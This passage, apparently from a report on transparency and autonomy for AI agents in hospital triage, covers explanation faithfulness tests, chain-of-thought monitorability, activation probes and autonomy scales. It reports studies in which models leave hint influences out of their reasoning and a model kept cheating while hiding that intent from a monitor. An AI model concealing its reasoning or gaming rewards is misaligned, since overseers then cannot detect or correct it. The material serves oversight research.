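| How sure and how reliable | Certifiers, through evidence of testing | Not covered | Level 3, for a single prediction |
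| How its makers built it | Certifiers, from a technical specification up to source code and details of training data | Tier 1 | Not covered |

None of the levels for users in the IEEE draft requires the supplier to state how often the system is wrong. A hospital that relied on those levels alone could give a nurse a manual, a simulation and an explanation for every decision without telling her the system's error rate.

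### Readable models and later explanations

A person can find out why an agent made a recommendation in two ways. The first is to read the model directly, which works if it is something simple like a short list of rules. If the model is too complex to read, a second program can produce an explanation afterwards. For an agent that scores patients' risk, one common method is to make many small changes to a patient's record, measure how the risk score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results.

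Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the second approach in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a simple explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If a simple formula gives the same result as the model for 90% of 1,000 patients, it gives a different result for the other 100. Even where the results match, the formula may use different facts.

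Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. She wrote that simple and complex methods often do about equally well on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A few rules about age and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did.

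One reply to Rudin is that much useful information, such as chest scans and free-text triage notes, doesn't come in tables. Nobody has written a short list of rules that works well on chest scans. But in the tuberculosis test by Grari and colleagues, word-based rules outscored small language models on average, which gives Rudin's view some support even for free text, although the rules were hard to read.

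The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors relied on evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did so. On this view, a hospital should care more about careful tests of accuracy than about explanations.

Whether a system counts as "readable" also depends on the reader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody can understand from systems that a person could understand in principle but not in practice. The second kind includes a decision tree with 10,000 branches, or a model whose makers retrain it every month when a full review takes three months.

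Wood and Rebera think good judgement can make up for some opacity. In one of their examples, an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a security officer looks at the video and sees no weapon. The officer doesn't need to know why the program made the mistake. If the program controlled a weapon, the same mistake could kill someone before anybody checked.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the person has another way to check the output. The security officer can watch the video, and the triage nurse can examine the patient. A judge deciding on bail needs a prediction about the future and has nothing comparable to check it against. Rudin's argument is strongest in cases like the judge's. It also applies to the nurse when a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, because the hospital then gains little by choosing the opaque one.

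### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be medically sensible without being faithful, so a doctor's approval shows only that it is plausible. Testers can learn more about faithfulness by changing the agent's inputs, using copies of old records so that no patient is affected.

Suppose the triage agent flags a 78-year-old woman and writes: "See first because of low oxygen and confusion. Age played no part." Because a language model's output varies, the testers run her record through the agent 20 times, and it flags her 19 times.

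They first change an input cited in the agent's explanation, raising her oxygen from 91% to 98%, and run the record another 20 times with everything else unchanged. If the agent now flags her in only 7 runs, oxygen did matter. If it still flags her in 19, the explanation may be false, or her confusion may have been enough on its own. The testers can find out which by changing both inputs together.

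Next, they restore her original oxygen reading and change an input that, according to the agent, did not matter. If they change her age to 38 and the number of flags falls to 8, age did affect the recommendation. The agent's statement about age was then wrong, even though age may well be a good medical reason to see someone sooner.

In the last test, the testers add a hint to each of 500 old records, such as "Previous shift thinks this patient can wait". They compare the agent's recommendations with and without the hint. Where the recommendation changed, they check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changed 80 recommendations and the reasoning mentioned it in 30 of these, the agent disclosed the influence 37.5% of the time.

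Some of those 80 changes may be due to chance. The testers can estimate how many by running the unaltered records twice. If 20 recommendations change between two identical runs, about 20 of the 80 probably had nothing to do with the hint, and the testers can't expect the agent to have mentioned it in those cases.

These tests can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not that it is complete, because testers only find the influences they thought of changing.

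### Measurements of language models' written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can't rely on this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

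*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on newer models with freely downloadable weights and compared each model's written reasoning with its final answer. Three models showed an extreme gap between the two.

| Model | Working mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A nurse who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned about the hints, but an auditor who could read its reasoning would have found nearly all of them. A hospital should therefore find out which text its supplier keeps and which it shows.

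The overall results depended heavily on the method used to mark the reasoning. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of it as faithful, while a method that combined text matching with another language model rated 82.6% as faithful. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's view. A supplier's claim that its agent is "80% faithful" means little unless the supplier also states the marking method, and two agents' scores are comparable only if the same judge marked both.

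In every model family, the reasoning was less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters in hospitals, where the notes contain many of colleagues' opinions.

Even reasoning that leaves out some influences can help people catch misconduct. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular kind of bad behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result for faithfulness is not evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. For example, the triage agent's working might never mention age but say "skip the blood result to save time". An auditor looking for skipped steps would catch that.

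In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one language model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then trained the model being monitored with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. An approver should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability a goal of training, so developers may also be able to make models easier to monitor.

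Scores also vary a lot by task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied two small models that pass information through the same layers several times, which lets them do more work without writing it down. With four passes, the larger model's average monitorability score was 74.7%. It scored above 99% on questions about law, general knowledge and preferences, but 57% on health and 32% on safety. With eight passes, the average was almost the same, at 74.8%, but the health score rose to 71% and the science score fell from 65% to 51%. A hospital should therefore ask for results on tasks like its own, because the average doesn't show these differences.

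New designs could make written reasoning less informative in larger models too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites press reports from September 2026 about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which safety experts feared would make models harder to control. Raters therefore shouldn't apply one model's faithfulness results to its successor, even if the supplier sells both under the same product name.

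### Reading a model's internal state

Another approach is to examine a model's activations instead of the text it writes. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each point where an agent might make a function call. One probe predicted whether a call was needed. The other predicted whether the next call would be low-risk (such as looking something up), medium-risk (such as writing a record), or high-risk (such as logging in or sending a message).

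At each step, they took the text available before the model acted and averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then converted these averages into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each nonzero entry, or feature, tends to respond to a recognisable theme, such as passwords. Finally, the probe used logistic regression to turn the features into a probability.

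The first probe was right in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a call. When Tatsat and Shater ran GPT-OSS on held-out tasks, it failed to make 34.2% of the calls it needed. The probe flagged 258 of these 343 missed calls. A similar probe in the triage agent might warn the nurse that the agent was about to rank a patient without opening a blood result it needed.

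In the GPT-OSS test, the second probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, or 71%, so a hospital could not rely on it as the only safeguard against a dangerous action. Its overall accuracy of 90.3% is less informative, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk and a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%.

Tatsat and Shater also removed the features that mattered most to the first probe. Removing the top ten reversed its prediction for GPT-OSS in 4 of 10 steps, while removing random features had almost no effect. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed the prediction in only 1 of 10 steps. This shows which features the probe depends on, but not that they cause the model to make a call. The features' labels are also rather vague, and the strongest ones for GPT-OSS include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

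In Tatsat and Shater's tests, probes that read the raw activations were somewhat more accurate on the same kind of data than the version with labelled features. They still prefer the labelled version because an auditor can inspect it. Anyone who builds a monitor faces a choice between an opaque version and a readable one, much like the choice in Rudin's argument.

All these methods need access to the model's activations. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet can't run them unless the developer cooperates.

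### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four replied with substantive comments.

Agents vary in how much they disclose about what they do and why. Ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed record of actions along with visible reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record. A summary is less reliable for the hint test because it may omit the sentence in which the model mentioned the hint.

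Developers publish much less about reliability and safety. Of 240 safety-related entries, 135 were empty. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine developers reported capability scores for their agents, but often without the matching safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The rest had at most documents about the underlying model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its functions, memory and instructions.

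Business products had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, for example, states that an outside company tested the security of its Breeze agents, but gives no methods or results. Companies that build agents on another firm's model may lack some of this information themselves, since they can't inspect how that firm trained it.

The index covers general-purpose agents, so a specialised triage product would not appear in it. It also includes only public information, and a hospital can demand more before signing a contract. But judging by the figures, a hospital that doesn't ask will often get very little information.

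### Two versions of the triage agent

A hospital can rate each part from 0 to 3 for a particular person. A 0 means the person can find out nothing, and a 1 means they get a statement they can't check. A 2 means they can check a sample, or a case later. A 3 means they can check any case in the time they have.

Suppose the hospital is comparing two products. The first is a points score. It gives 3 points for oxygen below 92%, 3 for chest pain, 2 for a pulse above 110 and 2 for an age of 65 or over, and flags anyone with at least 5 points. Omar is 72 and has an oxygen level of 91%, a pulse of 95 and no chest pain, so he gets 3 + 2 = 5 points and a flag. The nurse can also see that he would have had only 2 points with an oxygen level of 93%. However, the supplier copied the points from an older product and doesn't know who chose them, and nobody has tested them on this hospital's patients.

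The second product is a language-model agent that chooses which records to open and then writes a recommendation with reasons. The supplier logs every function call and has measured the agent's errors on 5,000 of the hospital's past visits. In the hint test, the agent's reasoning mentioned the hint in 30 of the 80 cases where the recommendation changed. The supplier names the underlying model but can't say what data the model's developer trained it on.

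| Part | Points score: nurse | Points score: auditor | Language-model agent: nurse | Language-model agent: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | 3: the screen shows every input and the total | 3: the log holds the same facts | 2: the log is too long to read during a shift | 3: the log shows every call |
| Why it did it | 3: the nurse can add up the points | 3: the auditor can do the same | 1: the reasons are clear, but the nurse can't check them | 2: the auditor can change inputs and plant hints in a sample |
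| How sure and how reliable | 0: nobody has tested it | 0: nobody has tested it | 1: the nurse sees the supplier's error rates | 2: the auditor can rerun the past visits |
| How its makers built it | 1: the rules are visible, but their origin is unknown | 1: the supplier has no further records | 1: the nurse knows the model's name | 1: the auditor can't see the training data |

Adding up these ratings would be a mistake. The auditor's ratings total 7 for the points score and 8 for the language-model agent, which makes the second look slightly more transparent even though the nurse can't check any of its reasons.

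The hospital can also fix one product's weakness more easily than the other's. It could run the points score on the same 5,000 visits within days, which would raise that product's reliability rating for the auditor from 0 to 2. It has no similar fix for the language-model agent's reasons, because more hint tests would only measure the problem. If the run shows that the points score finds about as many urgent patients as the language-model agent, with no more false alarms, the hospital should choose the points score. If the language-model agent finds many more, the hospital may have good grounds to prefer it, provided the nurse has time to examine the patients instead of relying on the agent's reasons.

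## When an agent should reason as its user does

Two triage agents could find the same number of urgent patients but reason very differently. One might weigh the signs a nurse would weigh, while the other adds up dozens of measurements in a way no nurse would. In their position paper, Keswani and colleagues argue that some people will trust only the first kind to make high-stakes decisions for them, and that developers should therefore learn to build it. They say an AI has cognitive alignment if it reasons much as its user does and reports that reasoning faithfully.

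### Three types of AI

The position paper's classification combines an AI's decision process with its transparency.

| Type | Can it say accurately how it decided? | How it reasons | A triage agent of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-hidden | No | Not specified | Writes fluent reasons that leave out what changed its recommendation |
| Machine-reasoning | Yes | In a way that can feel foreign, and very differently from the user | Adds up 60 weighted measurements and shows the sum |
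| Human-reasoning | Yes | As a thoughtful, informed person would | Checks breathing, then circulation, then pain, and reports each check |

The language-model triage agent is process-hidden, since its stated reasoning often left out the hint that had changed its recommendation. It may not reason like a nurse even if the reasons it gives sound like a nurse's. A hospital has to test whether the agent's explanations faithfully describe how it reaches its recommendations before it can usefully ask whether the agent reasons as a nurse does.

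Whether an AI agent counts as machine-reasoning or human-reasoning depends on the user. A nurse who trained with a points score would recognise the reasoning of an agent that adds up points. A nurse who looks for one danger sign at a time might find that reasoning unfamiliar, even though both nurses can read it equally well.

Keswani and colleagues think common training methods rarely produce human-reasoning AI. Developers usually collect people's choices without their reasons and train a model to make the same choices. If the model is a neural network, nobody can verify how it chooses. Even if the model is a readable formula, people may not have used a formula to make the choices it copies.

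### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the US to find out whether people want cognitive alignment. Respondents had to assume that all three types were equally accurate, and 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI.

Participants then chose a type of AI for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred human-reasoning AI for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Machine-reasoning AI was more popular for troubleshooting software, analysing investment risk and flagging card fraud. Participants were least likely to have a preference when the task was forecasting weather or scheduling meetings.

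The survey also described two life-and-death cases in detail. In one, participants imagined buying an autonomous vehicle that would have to decide whom to protect in an unavoidable accident. In the other, they imagined running a hospital where an AI allocated kidneys when staff were short. Most participants rated accuracy as essential. Over a quarter also rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter rated this very desirable. More than half wanted truthful explanations, easy explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and an AI that corrects errors they would be prone to themselves.

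For both cases, participants ranked six systems that differed in type, in how easy they were to understand and in whether the user could modify their reasoning. The top three, in order, were:

1. human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable
2. human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand but not modifiable
3. machine-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable.

Participants preferred familiar reasoning they couldn't change over unfamiliar reasoning they could. But every human-reasoning option was easy to understand, so we can't tell from the ranking whether people would still want human-like reasoning if it were hard to follow.

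Another result makes familiarity look less important. Participants rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust, from 0 to 5, once for low-stakes and once for high-stakes situations. When stakes were high, they rated a clear explanation 0.80 points higher and accuracy 0.65 points higher. They rated an AI that decides as they would only 0.37 points higher, the smallest difference among the five.

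The wording may also have made human-reasoning AI more appealing. Its description mentioned "a thoughtful, informed person", while the description of machine-reasoning AI included the word "foreign". Many participants who explained their preference said only that they wanted to know how the AI reached its answer, which machine-reasoning AI would also tell them.

The survey stipulated equal accuracy, so it cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning, or whether they would make better decisions with it. In the ranking questions, "accuracy" meant agreement with what the participant would decide given enough time and information, so an AI with better judgement than the participant would have counted as less accurate. People may also like a feature without it changing what they do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants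 welcomed explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice. Keswani and colleagues themselves write that cognitive alignment would not be enough to justify using AI in medical triage or military decisions.

### Matching choices without matching reasons

An AI can make the same choices as a person for different reasons. Suppose a surgeon decides which of two patients gets a kidney by excluding anyone who would gain less than a year of life, then picking whoever has waited longer. A developer trains an AI on the surgeon's past choices, and the AI instead learns to double the years a patient would gain, add the years waited, and pick the patient with the higher score.

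| Patients | Rule one (surgeon) | Rule two (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First gains 5 years, has waited 6; second gains 4, has waited 3 | First, who has waited longer | First, by 16 points to 11 |
| First gains 0.5 years, has waited 12; second gains 4, has waited 3 | Second, because the first would gain less than a year | First, by 13 points to 11 |

If all the past cases resembled the first row, the AI would match the surgeon every time. But when a patient like the one in the second row arrived, the AI would give the kidney to someone who would gain six months from it.

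Even if both patients would gain more than a year, the rules disagree when the patient who has waited less would gain more, by over half the difference in waiting time. Suppose one patient would gain 5 years and has waited 3, and another would gain 2 and has waited 5. The surgeon picks the second patient, but the AI picks the first, by 13 points to 9.

If the patients who had waited longest also usually had the most to gain, a perfect match between the AI's and the surgeon's decisions on 1,000 old cases is weak evidence that they use the same rule. A better test is to have both decide cases where plausible rules give different answers. This can only rule out rules the testers thought of.

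Real choices show the same problem. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds of model to people's choices between pairs of kidney patients. They fitted each person separately, using 70% of that person's choices and testing on the rest. They also used simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written.

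Their own model first converts each fact about a patient into a score, which need not rise steadily. For instance, one dependent can get the same score as three. The model then adds up each patient's scores and turns the difference between the two totals into a probability that the person will choose the first patient. Logistic regression is the special case in which each extra year adds a fixed amount to the score, and so does each extra dependent.

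| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The first three models process the facts very differently but predict real people's choices about equally well. Similar scores can hide differences in how well models capture a decision rule. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model predicted 76% of its choices and logistic regression 74%, but only the two-stage model clearly showed the jump at six years.

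With real people, nobody knows the true rule to check a model against. The two-stage model suggests that one participant cared about years gained only when a patient had no dependents. That may be right, but a good fit doesn't prove it, just as rule two's perfect record didn't prove how the surgeon decided.

Asking people for their reasons helps, up to a point. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Ten used cut-offs or otherwise gave a fact uneven weight, so the surgeon's one-year limit is a realistic kind of rule. One participant gave two dependents no more weight than one, reasoning that a child's loss of a parent is enormous either way. Some participants decided by a single most important fact, and others gave each patient points. During the interview,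 four changed their minds about what mattered.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Keswani and colleagues quote an opposing view that "trust in AI should be primarily based on its objective performance". On this view, a hospital that knows how often an agent is right doesn't also need it to reason like a nurse.

When asked to choose between accuracy and explanations, many people choose accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public. Over five days, jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted on three systems. One system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, another gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate than the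 expert.

| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

A note from one jury's discussion of transplants reads, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the criminal justice case, by contrast, jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and challenge it. The comparison between fields isn't entirely fair, because the medical witnesses included people directly affected by such decisions, while the other witnesses were prospective users of the systems.

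Larger studies had similar results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. Participants rated explanations as more important when stakes were high and resources scarce. But when they had to trade explanations off against accuracy, they tended to favour accuracy, and slightly more so under those same conditions. The researchers warn that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

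In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose as if they were responsible for putting a system into use. Participants favoured performance over transparency more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Their choices did not depend on whether the description gave an accuracy rate or an error rate, or on whether they would have to justify the choice.

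These studies compared explained with unexplained AI, so they don't directly test familiar against unfamiliar reasoning. But people who would give up all explanation for better kidney matching would probably not accept worse matching to get a familiar explanation.

The jurors' votes seem to contradict the survey's result on kidneys because the two groups were answering different questions. Jurors talked about rejected organs and failed transplants, which doctors can count afterwards. Survey participants imagined deciding which dying patient should receive a kidney, and no later result can show whether a parent of two should have come before someone who had waited longer. Cousins and colleagues say that kidney allocation has no "ground truth", so users have to judge the decision process itself. The same can apply to triage. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation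 to AI Systems* (2025) notes that decisions about critical casualties often have no single right answer and that experts disagree about them.

Keswani and colleagues respond to the view that performance is enough by agreeing that accuracy is among the most important grounds for trust and that many uses don't need cognitive alignment. They make only the modest claim that some people will want it for some decisions, and that developers can't yet reliably provide it. The survey supports the first part of this claim.

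Other critics expect human-like reasoning to reduce accuracy too much. The position paper argues that it need not in principle, and cites results from Cousins and colleagues in which the two-stage model did at least as well as the others. Those results measured how accurately the models predicted a person's choices about patients described by four or five facts, so they provide little evidence about whether a human-like method could match a neural network at reading chest scans or predicting which patients will collapse.

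Another objection is that nobody could collect enough data to model one person's reasoning. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, so that the developer learns more from each answer. The kidney interviews suggest this would be useful but slow, since people's reasons varied widely and sometimes changed.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes a related argument about values. An agent that may handle any problem needs values that match its user's almost perfectly. But for one specific kind of problem, it can be rational to rely on an agent with quite different values, provided it is more accurate or has better actions available. Triage is a single kind of problem, so by this argument an imperfect match need not rule an agent out.

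### Errors that unfamiliar reasoning can catch

An agent that reasons exactly like the nurse will tend to make the nurse's mistakes. Suppose the nurse alone would miss 10 of the week's 100 urgent patients, and the agent also misses 10. If they reason alike, they may well miss the same 10, and then the agent adds nothing. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1 patient will be missed by both, and the agent will flag the other nine that the nurse would have missed.

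Those nine benefit only if the nurse believes the agent. The agent also flags 90 patients who don't need urgent care, so the nurse could disagree with as many as 99 flags, of which only nine are right. If the nurse dismisses four of the nine because the reasons make no sense, five urgent patients go unnoticed instead of one, which is still better than ten but loses much of the benefit.

Keswani and colleagues accept that unfamiliar approaches can catch errors people miss, though they note that studies of people working with AI have had mixed results. They expect familiar reasoning to be easier to understand, but say nobody has tested this directly. An agent that reasons in an unfamiliar way might still get some of the benefit of familiar reasoning by pointing to a fact the nurse can check. "Potassium is 6.8, from a blood test 20 minutes ago" is useful even if no nurse would have found the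 result the way the agent did.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a user's criteria can steer that user's decisions, especially when the explanations are wrong but plausible. A supplier could make an agent more persuasive by having it cite whatever each nurse usually looks for, without changing how it ranks anyone. This is another reason to test for faithfulness first.

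### Whose reasoning, and for which part of the task

An agent that serves a department of 30 nurses has no single way of reasoning to copy. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues gave all participants the same two difficult pairs of patients, and they split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. An agent that copied any one participant would have seemed wrong to many of the others.

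People may tolerate some of these differences. The position paper describes research in which military medics were willing to hand triage decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own triage decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favored members of their own group. A hospital could similarly let an agent give waiting time somewhat more weight than a particular nurse would, but forbid it to consider whether a patient can pay.

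An agent also shouldn't copy everything its users do. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says that varied educational backgrounds matter but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on those choices would learn the same preference. They suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether the model or the decisions should change. Survey participants also wanted an AI to correct their errors, so they wanted its reasoning to be closer to their own at its best than to their reasoning when tired.

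For the triage agent, the hospital can separate prediction from priorities. It can compare the predicted chance that a patient will get worse within an hour with what happens. For these predictions, the hospital can accept unfamiliar reasoning if that reasoning finds more urgent patients and the nurse can still examine them. Outcome data can't settle whether a small difference in risk should outweigh a three-hour wait, because that is a question of priorities.

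The staff could write that part as a short rule that puts everyone with a risk above 20% first, in order of risk, and then everyone else in order of waiting time. Ordinary code can apply the rule, and the screen can show which part of it determined a patient's place. Before adopting it, the nurses could each rank a dozen invented patients whom this rule and its likely alternatives would order differently. If most of the nurses would put a patient with a 19% risk and a short wait ahead of one with a 2% risk and a long wait, the rule does not yet match how they think patients should be ranked, and they can change it before it affects any real patient.

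## How much authority to give the agent

Nurses and doctors can agree on a short rule for the queue, and ordinary code can apply it. If that is enough, the hospital doesn't need an agent that plans its own work, so it doesn't have to decide how much authority to give one.

### Whether the task needs an agent

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that a team write an "Agency Justification Record" before it chooses a design. They use "agent" more narrowly than Chai and Railton do, to mean a system that plans many steps and acts across several other systems. The record compares the task with six criteria, and a good candidate for an agent meets most of them. The last column applies the criteria to triage.

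| Criterion | What the team asks | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended steps | Is it impossible to fix the steps in advance? | Mostly no: the same few records matter for most patients |
| Unstructured context | Does the task depend on free text or ambiguous observations? | Yes: the nurses' notes are free text |
| Actions across systems | Must the software work in other systems, and not only produce content? | Partly: it reads several systems but changes none |
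| Evaluable progress | Can someone spot a bad course before it does harm? | Yes: the nurse can examine the patient |
| Bounded risk | Can the team limit the harm, for example with approvals? | Yes, if the nurse decides |
| Advantage over simpler options | Which measured gain would justify the complexity? | Unknown until someone tests it against the points score |

For the last criterion, the team has to set a threshold before it builds anything, because without one no result could show that choosing an agent was a mistake. In the paper's example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must cut delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A triage team might require an agent to find five more urgent patients in every 100, with no extra false alarms.

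Triage looks like a borderline case. The strongest argument for using a language model is that the notes are free text, but a fixed workflow can use a model to read them without letting it choose its own steps. Arora and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an agent that comments on programmers' code. The agent fails four of the six criteria, so they recommend a simpler pipeline and keep the record to justify that choice.

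They also rule out an agent, however many criteria it meets, if a fixed workflow already does the job well enough, if nobody can verify the outcomes, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Read literally, the last condition would exclude their own discharge agent, which they approve because a clinician signs off every discharge. The condition makes more sense if it applies only to actions the agent takes alone.

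If the team goes ahead, it writes an "Agentic Delegation Policy" that sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The discharge agent may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order. The policy also covers what the agent may remember, when it must hand over to a person, and which tests it must pass again after a model update. The policy must also specify when the agent gives up. Because an agent with no such limit may keep trying, the discharge agent stops if chart data are still missing after two hours.

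Arora and colleagues developed these documents with two senior practitioners and illustrated them with two invented systems. Nobody has yet tested whether the documents help teams make better decisions, but using them requires a team to write down choices that would otherwise appear only in a prompt or a settings file.

### The main scales

A three-tier policy does not distinguish between an agent that waits for approval and one that waits for an objection. An older scale does. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, reprint a version of its ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

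1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

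The scale measures several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person finds out afterwards. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the descriptions.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The triage agent acquires and analyses nearly all the information, suggests an action and carries out nothing. A single rating for the whole agent, such as "level 4", would hide how much it does in the first two stages, which can affect the nurse's decision. For example, if the agent fetches only six of a patient's ten old notes, a nurse who relies on it decides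 without seeing the other four.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

- As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a page.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
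- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user may have no way to take over directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise.

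The OECD (2021) uses four degrees of "action autonomy". With no autonomy, the system only supports a human. With low autonomy, the human is "in the loop" and has to agree before the system acts. With medium autonomy, the human is "on the loop" and can stop it, and with high autonomy, the human is "out of the loop".

The scales match only approximately, because Feng and colleagues describe a whole working relationship and the other two describe single actions.

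| What happens | Sheridan and Verplank | Choosing and acting, in the four-stage model | Feng and colleagues | OECD | Tool-like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent offers options or a suggestion | 2–4 | Person chooses and acts | Mostly operator | None | Yes |
| The agent acts if the person approves | 5 | Person chooses, agent acts | Operator to approver, for actions that need consent | Low | Yes, if the person can judge the output |
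| The agent acts unless the person objects in time | 6 | Agent does both | No exact match | Medium | No |
| The agent acts and may inform the person | 7–9 | Agent does both | Observer, or any action that needs no consent | Medium or high | No |
| The agent acts and ignores the person | 10 | Agent does both | Observer | High | No |

For consequential actions, an agent is tool-like only up to level 5, because from level 6 it can act without anyone's decision. The OECD (2022) rates a typical credit-scoring system as having medium autonomy, with a human on the loop. By this test, such a system is not a tool for the bank employee who operates it, even though the employee can intervene.

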